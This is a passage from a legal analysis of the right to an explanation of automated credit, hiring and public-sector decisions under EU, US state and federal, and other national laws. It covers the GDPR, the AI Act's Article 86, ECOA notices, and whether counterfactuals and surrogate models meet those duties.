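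The consumer can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Creditors must tell consumers about these rights. A recital mentions the main variables as part of the explanation, which is more specific than anything in the GDPR's text.

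The lender owes this explanation even if it bought the score from an agency. An applicant in the position of the woman in *SCHUFA* could now ask the lender about its assessment and the agency about its score. The lender could no longer just answer that it doesn't know how the agency calculates the score, so it has a reason to demand that information from the agency when it signs a contract.

Member states had to apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026. People refused a loan before that date generally have to rely on the GDPR. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. An applicant usually can't enforce it directly against a private lender if their member state hasn't passed the necessary law, because the directive is addressed to member states.

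### The AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, access to public benefits and the assessment of people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The refused applicant has no claim under Article 13, because the provider owes this information to the lender. If the lender developed the model for its own use, it is both the provider and the deployer.

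Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system and have a legal or similarly significant effect, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers every area in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and it includes decisions in which a human took part. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

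The GDPR and the credit directive will usually already give a refused borrower a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act matters more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading an AI system's ranking, because the recruiter's involvement may take the case outside the GDPR's right and job applicants have no equivalent of the credit directive.

### Did Article 86 move with the other rules?

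The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the European Commission wanted the start date to depend on the availability of technical standards. Parliament and the Council preferred a fixed date.

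Under the amended Article 113, published on EUR-Lex, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The amendment therefore postponed Article 13, which is in Section 2. Article 86 still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026 because it is in Chapter IX, which is not on the list of exceptions. The consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms this.

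However, the right may be of little use before December 2027. Article 86 refers to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but Article 6, which classifies those systems as high-risk, is in Section 1 and does not apply until then. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that the list in Annex III is clear enough by itself.

The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the new date in December 2027, the regulation applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. This rule covers every high-risk system in use today. Because it refers to "this Regulation", on a literal reading it also exempts deployers of these systems from Article 86. For systems intended for public authorities, providers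 and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

The text of the transitional rule better supports the literal reading, which would leave people with almost no one to enforce the right against for now. A court could still read the rule more narrowly, since its main purpose is presumably to spare companies from redesigning existing products, and giving an explanation rarely requires a redesign. The lawmakers also left Article 86 in place when they moved many other provisions.

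The delay also makes Article 86 harder to use in two other ways. Deployers of Annex III systems will have to tell people that they are subject to such a system, but this duty is in Section 3 and has also been delayed, so a rejected job applicant may never learn that one was used. And a company that bought its system can't yet rely on Article 13 to get the information it would need for an explanation.

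The penalties for breaching Article 86 are also less certain than under the GDPR, where a breach of the access right can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act sets maximum fines for breaching some duties, but Article 86 isn't among them, so the penalty depends mainly on national law. The EUR-Lex text lets the EU's AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, but the Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the same business as the system's provider.

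### Public bodies

Public bodies had a duty to give reasons long before machine learning became a concern. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes this duty on the EU's own institutions and agencies. National authorities have a similar duty when they apply EU law, in addition to any duty under national law. In *Heylens* (1987), French authorities had refused without explanation to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma. The Court of Justice held that a person in his position must be able to learn the reasons for the refusal, so that they can decide with full knowledge whether to go to court.

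This duty doesn't depend on personal data or on how much of the decision a computer made. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers, the Court raised the same concern about opaque models, warning that it may be impossible to understand why an AI program flagged someone and that this could deprive the person of an effective remedy in court. For that screening, it ruled out self-learning systems that change their assessment criteria without human intervention. A private lender has no such general duty to give reasons, so a borrower has to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive.

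### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. Article 22, now worded as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, would instead list the conditions under which controllers may make them. The amendment would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could then rely on the contract exception more easily, but would still have to let applicants contest the decision.

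The member states appear to have resisted this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, found in March that the Council's first compromise text seemed to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. In a June note on the proposal, the Council of the EU asked the member states' ambassadors for guidance on three open issues: trade secrets under another law, cookie choices and the reporting of cyber incidents.

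In June, a joint draft report from two European Parliament committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The main GDPR changes White describes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* concern pseudonymised data, biometric verification and AI training. Parliament and the Council can begin negotiations only once Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The current Article 22 applies until a new text takes effect.

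## What must be explained under the law of the United States and other countries?

In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why, whether a computer or a loan officer made the decision. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending. The details are in section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the act, and in an official commentary on it. No federal law creates a similar duty for automated decisions in general. A rejected job applicant usually has to rely on state law, and an employee dismissed by a public body may be able to rely on the Constitution.

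### Specific and principal reasons

The lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal must be in writing. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the notice must contain either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant may ask for them within 60 days. The lender must give the same notice when it closes an account, makes its terms worse or refuses to raise a credit limit.

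Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The commentary, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The regulation sets no number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks giving more than four is unlikely to help.

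Under the two-of-three rule, the notice would have to list income and time in the job, since the lender refused the loan because of both. The payment record counted in the applicant's favour, so listing it would be inaccurate. But the notice could contain only the words "income" and "length of employment", because a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted. The applicant might never learn that a change in either one would have been enough to get the loan. A European lender whose computer made the decision would have to explain the procedure and principles it applied. The American duty covers more decisions but requires less information about each.

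Many lenders combine a score with human judgement, and the commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scorecard but a loan officer refuses them after reading the file, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the scorecard used the same facts. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer then refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from both stages.

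The lender's language model from an earlier section doesn't fit this scheme well, because it isn't a person and it reads a whole file instead of scoring a fixed list of factors. The general accuracy requirement still applies, so the notice would probably have to mention both the staff note and the short time in the job. "A member of staff advised against it" would hardly be specific, so the lender would have to find out why that person wanted to refuse the loan.

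### Key factors in a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a different list. It applies when a lender bases a refusal at least partly on a report from a credit agency. The lender must name the agency and disclose any credit score it used, along with up to four key factors that lowered the score. It must add a fifth if the number of recent inquiries about the applicant was also a key factor.

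These factors explain the score, which may have little to do with the refusal. Suppose the refused applicant has a credit score of 760 on a scale that ends at 850. The key factors might be a high balance on one card and a recently opened account. They explain why the score isn't higher, but the lender refused the loan because of income and time in the job, which don't normally affect a credit score. The lender would still refuse an applicant who paid off the card in response. For this reason, the CFPB says in its commentary that listing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. Telling the applicant that the lender used a credit report doesn't satisfy it either.

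The applicant can't get the missing reasons from the credit agency either. Under the FCRA, the lender's notice must state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. But in the EU, an agency such as SCHUFA must itself give an explanation if the lender draws strongly on its score.

What a lender must disclose also depends on where it got the information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rent history. If the lender got the history from a consumer report, it must identify the company that supplied the report, and the applicant can ask that company for a free copy and dispute any errors. If the landlord gave the history to the lender directly, the FCRA requires only that the lender describe the nature of the information, and only if the applicant asks in writing.

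### Preventing discrimination and informing applicants

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says the duty to give reasons has two purposes, citing court decisions and a 1976 Senate report. Lenders who know they will have to explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake in the lender's information. The Senate also expected the notices to increase competition between lenders.

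In the earliest of those decisions, *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), the finance company had told a car buyer that his credit references were insufficient. A federal appeals court found this reason too ambiguous to satisfy the act because the buyer could not tell what was wrong with his references.

Both purposes require an accurate explanation. A model might rely heavily on an applicant's neighbourhood while its post-hoc explanation lists income as the main factor. The lender would then cite income, which looks harmless, so nobody would ask about the neighbourhood, and the applicant would try to raise their income even though it hardly affected the decision.

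### Is complexity a defence?

Some lenders use models that make it difficult or impossible to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The CFPB concluded in its 2022 circular that these lenders must still give reasons, and that the duty is the same whatever technology a lender uses. A lender may not use a complex algorithm that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own model is no defence. The bureau added in a footnote that lenders must be able to validate post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate the model.

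A second circular, 2023-03, covered the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for the lender to tick. The CFPB said that a lender may not choose the nearest reason on the list if it isn't the real one. For example, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be accurate enough. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too general. This is relevant to models with many variables because they often use information that no standard form mentions.

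The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a notice that covered 67 guidance documents. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, in the National Consumer Law Center's online library, records the withdrawal of the first circular and links to the centre's argument for the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn guidance.

That case is fairly strong. The circulars only interpreted the law, and their withdrawal left ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary in place. None of these contains an exception for complex models. The point about sample forms has its own basis in an appendix to Regulation B, under which a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason if it didn't use that reason. A lender that pleaded complexity would have to persuade a court to read an exception into the text. Applicants have lost a federal regulator that publicly rejects the defence. They can still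 sue under ECOA, although someone who receives an inaccurate notice may not know they have grounds to do so.

### The 2026 changes and the bank regulators

The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, and two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs, lists three disputed changes. The new rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, prohibits certain credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups, and ends liability for policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. None of these changes concerns the notice of reasons in section 1002.9.

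The last change does limit what an applicant can do with a notice. Suppose the notice lists the applicant's postcode as a principal reason for the refusal. Under the old rule, the applicant could argue that using postcodes excluded more minority applicants without good reason, but now they would need evidence that the lender treated people differently because of race, which a list of factors rarely provides.

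In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS. The lender's data on time in the job come from such records. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also gave its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

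ECOA already entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons, and national banks must provide it whatever the OCC's framework covers. The criticism is stronger as a point about enforcement. An applicant can rarely check a stated reason against the model, but an examiner inside the bank can. Examiners are less likely to do so if their instructions don't mention it.

### Colorado and California

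Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the original took effect. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. It applies if a system's output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome. The act does not cover a tool that only summarises a loan file for an employee, but it normally covers one that recommends refusal, even if the employee makes the final decision.

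After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The person can ask the company to correct wrong data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

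No item on this list is expressly a reason for the decision. The 2024 act would have required companies to disclose the principal reasons, but the law firm Davis Polk lists "detailed consumer disclosures" among the things the legislature dropped. A company could perhaps comply by writing, "Our system gave your application a low score, and an employee refused it on that basis." The attorney general can set stricter standards for describing a system's role. Under the current act, the employee who reviews a decision has a stronger claim to an explanation than the person it affects, because the reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output.

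The law firm Cooley describes a limited safe harbour, under which a lender that sends the notices required by ECOA and the FCRA also complies with Colorado's notice rules. The Colorado General Assembly limited this to federal notices that themselves meet the state's requirements. An ordinary ECOA notice doesn't mention a model, so the lender would have to add a short statement that it used one and tell the applicant how to find out more. A Colorado borrower should then learn the principal reasons for the decision, as federal law requires, and the system's role in it, as state law requires, while a rejected job applicant is entitled only to learn the system's role.

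The act doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets, but they must tell the person if they withhold information on this ground. In the EU, a data protection authority or a court must decide whether a company can do so. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary, adds that until 2030 the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

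The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, but the date had not changed by late November. The state's Department of Law has adopted the detailed rules. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), they extend to automated decisions about existing loans and specify when a company may refuse a request for human review. Early enforcement may be light. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce writes that the department promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". He objects that the promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply.

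California's rules on automated decisions, which are part of its privacy law, take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that many systems may fall outside the rules because the privacy law has a limited scope. The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter reads an AI ranking, considers the other evidence and has the authority to disagree, Colorado's act can still apply but California's rules do not.

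When California's rules do apply, they require more. A person can ask how the technology processed their information to produce its output about them, and how the business used that output. This is close to the European standard. But the state's privacy law exempts personal information that lenders collect subject to federal financial privacy law, including most of what goes into a consumer loan application. The refused applicant would therefore still depend mainly on ECOA.

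### The Houston teachers

The U.S. Constitution may require an explanation when a public body uses a model. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking away someone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A teacher's contract can count as property, so a school district that wants to end it early must tell the teacher why, in enough detail for the teacher to point out errors.

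The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by a statistical model that estimated their effect on pupils' test scores, and it used low scores from the model as grounds for dismissal. The software company SAS ran the model and kept its equations and code secret, even from the district. The teachers' union sued, and its expert got limited access to the system during the case but still could not reproduce the teachers' scores.

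In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court refused to dismiss the union's claim that the district had violated due process. The teachers' evaluation scores might have contained data-entry or programming errors, and the teachers could not check them without the equations and code. Because the model compared teachers with one another, correcting one score could also change others. The court did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, reasoning that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop using it for employment decisions. It rejected the union's other constitutional claims, including the argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for those decisions.

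The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify. The case therefore ended without a final judgment, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't help the refused loan applicant, because private lenders have no duty to provide due process.

The ruling leaves it unclear whether due process requires a model that people can understand. In Burrell's terms, the main obstacle in Houston was secrecy. If the district had used a neural network and disclosed everything, an expert could have confirmed a teacher's score without being able to say why it was low. That might address the court's concern about calculation errors, but it would not help a teacher who suspects the model is penalising them for something irrelevant.

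### Quebec, South Korea, the United Kingdom and India

Several other countries and regions have put explanation duties into their data protection or AI laws.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec: private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | Made exclusively by automated processing | On request, the personal information used, the reasons, and the principal factors and parameters |
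| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | Made by a fully automated system | On request, an explanation of the decision |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Involving "high-impact" AI, including loan screening | The result and the main criteria behind it, as far as technically possible |
| United Kingdom: UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A–22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and the logic involved |
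| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act, section 11 | No special rule for automated decisions | A summary of the personal data and how the organisation processes it |

Quebec's wording is the most specific, and unlike the EU's, it also covers decisions without a significant effect. The act doesn't define "parameters", but under the two-of-three rule they would probably be the income threshold, the two-year minimum and the cut-off of two conditions. An applicant who received these would know the whole rule, while an American applicant might receive only the words "income" and "length of employment". A Quebec lender with a large neural network would presumably have to describe the factors that mattered most instead of listing weights.

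South Korea has a separate credit law that lets people ask lenders and credit agencies for the main criteria and data behind an automated assessment. The country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes the most allowance for complex models, because it requires explanations only as far as they are technically possible. Under that act, a Korean lender could argue that its model is too complex to explain, an argument the CFPB rejected in 2022. Article 37-2 of the data protection act still applies if the lender's system is fully automated.

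The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions more freely, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about these decisions and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. People can still ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the EU court ruled that these words include a genuine right to an explanation. British courts may take that ruling into account but aren't bound by it, and could read the same words more narrowly.

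India's 2023 act gives people no right to an explanation of an automated decision. An organisation that uses personal data to make a decision about someone must take care that the data are complete, accurate and consistent, but it doesn't have to say how it used them. Banking rules have given borrowers some protection. In 2007 the Reserve Bank of India told banks to state in writing the main reasons for rejecting any loan application. Like ECOA, that instruction didn't distinguish between human and automated decisions.

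## Does a partial or approximate explanation satisfy the law?

Neither the GDPR nor ECOA requires a lender to disclose its whole model, so a lawful explanation can be partial. It is harder to say which parts a lender may leave out. The lender might omit the factors that mattered least, describe its process in plain words, or tell the applicant only what would have changed the result. Approximation raises a separate problem, because a lender that explains a complex model through a surrogate, or lets a language model write the reason, may tell the applicant something false.

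### Leaving out minor factors

American lenders must give all the principal reasons for adverse action in an ECOA notice, but they may leave out minor factors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms, quotes the official commentary on this: "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". The bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, but the commentary is still in force.

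The rule is awkward to apply when reasons tie. If an applicant loses the same number of points on each of ten variables, all ten are equally principal reasons. On a literal reading, the lender would have to list them all, although the bureau thinks that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

The best evidence that EU law does not require a complete explanation is the wording of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's case about the €10 phone contract. In paragraph 38, the Court framed the question as whether a person may demand an "exhaustive" explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Its answer in paragraph 66 repeats most of those words but omits "exhaustive". In paragraph 59, the Court treats a detailed description of every step as inadequate because it would not be concise or intelligible enough, so a European lender sometimes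 has to leave details out.

Paragraph 61 sets the limit by requiring that the person be able to understand which of their data the controller used. On a strict reading, the lender has to name every piece of personal data that went into the decision, even if it made little difference. A European lender should therefore mention the refused applicant's clean payment record, because the computer used it, whereas an American ECOA notice shouldn't list it.

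A complete list of a thousand variables would be unreadable. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of April 2026 addresses this problem by recommending layered explanations. The person first gets a short overview with the most relevant data and can then click through to the rest. This seems the best answer available, since the lender can be brief without withholding anything, but a draft from one national authority doesn't bind the courts.

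Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of only the "main elements" of a decision. Sovrano and colleagues conclude that this explanation need not be complete, but that it may leave out only features that are irrelevant to the output. These two conclusions are hard to reconcile under their own definitions, because an explanation that leaves out only irrelevant features covers everything relevant. The words "main elements" fit the first conclusion better.

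### Describing the process in plain words

EU law requires an explanation in plain words, so a lender can't satisfy Article 15 of the GDPR merely by handing over a complex formula (paragraph 59). Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, cited in paragraph 60, the controller should find "simple ways" to tell the person the rationale or criteria for a decision, but need not disclose the full algorithm.

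A plain description can still be useless. "Our system compares your details with those of past borrowers and estimates how likely you are to repay" is true of almost any credit model, and a refused applicant learns nothing from it.

National authorities had objected to vague descriptions before the Court ruled. In March 2022 the Swedish authority fined Klarna Bank over the transparency of its automated credit decisions, as Mike recounts in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026). Klarna's privacy notice listed types of data, such as contact and financial information, but the authority also wanted it to state the circumstances that always lead to a refusal.

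Computer scientists would call those circumstances sufficient reasons. A lender with the two-of-three rule could print all of them in its privacy notice, but for a neural network, even checking whether something is a sufficient reason can be intractable. The Swedish standard is therefore much harder for some lenders to meet than for others, and under paragraph 61 a lender cannot use its choice of a complicated model as an excuse.

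Dutch courts ruled similarly in drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe the Amsterdam District Court's March 2021 rulings as the first in which a court recognised a GDPR right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. The drivers won more on appeal in 2023, when, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, the court ordered Uber to explain how it uses drivers' data and profiling in its system for setting pay and prices.

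Providing poor information can also be expensive. The Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million for unlawful automated decisions and insufficient information on profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Because the fine covers both, we can't tell from it how large a fine for a bad explanation alone would be.

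Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, examined cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. In Mike's summary, these bodies consistently required the particular decision to be explained well enough for the person to contest it. They disagreed over whether Article 15(1)(h) applies to decisions that Article 22 does not cover.

It is still unclear how much a lender must disclose about weights. The Vienna court had asked whether CK was entitled to know the influence of each variable on her rating, but the Court of Justice didn't answer directly. Under the Dutch authority's draft, a personal explanation includes the weighting of factors and any intermediate steps, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). Similarly, Germany's highest civil court rejected SCHUFA's blanket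 reliance on trade secrecy and held that the agency must explain how it weighs each type of data, as Rijo reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026). The same court had let SCHUFA keep its formula secret in 2014. A court in Dresden must now rehear four cases, so the exact extent of disclosure isn't settled even in Germany.

An American lender has to explain much less. Under the commentary, it "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so ECOA doesn't require an account of the process. The lender also can't give such an account in place of the reasons. "Our system estimated a high risk of default" would fail because it doesn't name a factor.

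### Giving only a counterfactual

The Court of Justice came closest to approving a method in paragraph 62. It said that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

The Court was cautious here, leaving the finding to the national judge and limiting its remark to profiling of the kind in the case. It also referred to "the extent to which" a variation would have changed the result, which suggests that the person should learn about more than one possible change.

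In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) doubted that a counterfactual alone would be enough, because it gives a very limited account of how a model reached a decision. They also relied on Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the Court, who had argued in *SCHUFA* that a person should learn about the method, the reasons for the result, and the factors with their weight "on an aggregate level". Fresz and colleagues recommended giving several types of explanation together, such as a counterfactual and a feature attribution. The Court has since been more favourable to counterfactuals than they expected, but their advice still makes sense because a lender has to tell the applicant which data it used, and a counterfactual usually mentions only the data that would have to change.

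A counterfactual can be very informative, as in a real case that PPC Land reports from the Dutch draft. A lender automatically rejected a Finnish man's loan application. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. The lender might have been able to tell him, just as truthfully, that he needed a higher income. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant in their loan data, so a lender that wants to avoid an embarrassing one will usually have others to choose from. A court that applies paragraph 62 should therefore ask which counterfactuals the lender left out.

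Under ECOA, a true counterfactual can miss the principal reason for a refusal. Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 100 and an applicant scores 98. Compared with a typical successful applicant, they lost 40 points for late payments and 2 for low savings. Slightly higher savings would have got them the loan, but late payments were the principal reason for the refusal. A notice that mentioned only savings would break the rule against excluding that reason. If the counterfactuals cover every principal factor, the notice probably complies, because it shows the applicant what those factors were.

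### Relying on a surrogate

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the result the agency explained to CK didn't seem to match the profile used to refuse her. Under paragraph 65, the agency has to explain the procedure and principles behind the "actual" profile. A lender that explains its refusals through a surrogate is in a similar position whenever the surrogate and the model give different results.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in the first footnote of its withdrawn circular that lenders had to be able to validate such approximations, which it thought "may not be possible with less interpretable models". The commentary's accuracy requirement remains, and a lender can't know whether it meets that requirement if it has never compared its explanations with its model.

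Neither the GDPR nor ECOA sets an acceptable error rate. If a lender's explanation method names the right reasons in 95% of refusals, 500 out of 10,000 refused applicants would get wrong ones. Both laws give rights to each applicant separately, so the 95% average would be little help against a complaint from one of the 500. The lender would do better to check each refusal letter before sending it, by changing the facts named in the letter and running the model again.

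### Can an explanation be both simple and true?

A European lender's explanation has to be simple under paragraphs 59 and 60 and truthful under paragraphs 58 and 65. These duties seem to conflict when the model is large, because a full account is too long and a short one leaves out most of the calculation.

Metikoš (2025) argues in *A Procedural Sedative* that the GDPR provides "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". In his view, the Court excluded technical information such as the formula, so companies can choose reassuring explanations that outsiders cannot assess.

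This reads too much into the judgment. A false account doesn't explain the procedure "actually applied", however simple it is. The Court held only that a formula is not enough by itself. A lender may still add one, and a data protection authority can demand any information it needs. Metikoš's point about checking the explanation is stronger. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be broad enough for the person to tell if it is accurate, and the Court never said that it must. Paragraph 63 deals with verifying personal data, such as a date of birth, not the explanation.

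The conflict also shrinks if we separate leaving things out from getting things wrong. "With your income and time in the job, we would have refused you whatever your payment record" leaves out most of what a complex model does, but it can be true, and the lender can test it. "We do not lend to people with your income" is even simpler, but it is false if the lender lends to some people with that income. The Court allows, and even requires, the lender to leave things out, but nothing in the judgment allows a false statement for the sake of simplicity.

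Fresz and colleagues similarly suggest that when company directors have to check a model's advice, an explanation may simplify how variables interact, as long as it does so explicitly and still seems plausible to the directors. They also apply most of these requirements to explanations for people affected by a decision. They want an estimate of how likely the explanation is to be correct, because current methods rarely guarantee correctness.

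In 2024 an Amsterdam court found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation, according to PPC Land. A lender that writes "your income may have been the main reason" is being honest about its method, but it might face the same objection. It could often resolve the doubt by running its own model a few more times.

For some models there may be no short, true statement that is also useful. The Dutch authority cites a study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it. The authority doubts that a sufficient technique exists yet for the most opaque models, those with many inputs and irregular effects. Before deploying such a model, an organisation has to find out whether it will be able to explain the model's decisions. The bureau's circular took much the same position on lenders in the United States.

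The Dutch view is hard to reconcile with paragraph 62. A lender can look for counterfactuals in any model it can run, even an opaque one, and the Court thought that this kind of information might be enough. The draft may therefore demand more than the GDPR does. The authority planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a workshop on the draft.

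### Matching methods to legal duties

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods a company should use to comply with the AI Act. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, then combined the ratings according to how strongly each article of the Act requires each property. They generated the first ratings with ChatGPT and changed every one of them after checking the literature.

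For Article 86, SHAP gets 5 for faithfulness, 4 for robustness and 3 for brevity. Dividing each by five and averaging gives 0.80, the highest score. Anchors come next with 0.68. By the same formula, DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, gets about 0.67, and LIME gets 0.40.

The researchers warn that the scores are not proof of compliance. SHAP gets the full score for faithfulness only when its values are exact, and with many variables lenders usually have to estimate them. Its stability score of 4 also seems high given the results of Hwang and colleagues, who found that the top-ranked variable for a neural network often changed from one run to the next. Even a perfectly faithful attribution doesn't show the applicant what would have happened with a higher income.

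State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts instead. They invented a bank that uses a random forest to decide on credit, and explained its decisions with SHAP, DiCE and LORE. LORE gives one rule for the actual outcome and another for a different outcome. The experts answered a questionnaire as the bank's legal consultant. The researchers received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews.

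The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues couldn't say that any method complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, which is also how the Court of Justice reasoned in *Dun & Bradstreet*. Nine experts are too few to show what lawyers in general think. The researchers also assumed that the explanations were true to the model, so the complaints were about content and presentation, but real explanations could also be inaccurate.

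The wider literature may not help companies much more. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) mentions a systematic review which found that most work meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so.

### Letting a language model write the reason

The reason the language model wrote for the loan file was true, but it didn't mention the staff note. If the lender copies that explanation into its letter, the letter leaves out a principal reason and probably fails under ECOA. If the lender followed the recommendation automatically, the explanation would also be a poor account of the procedure "actually applied".

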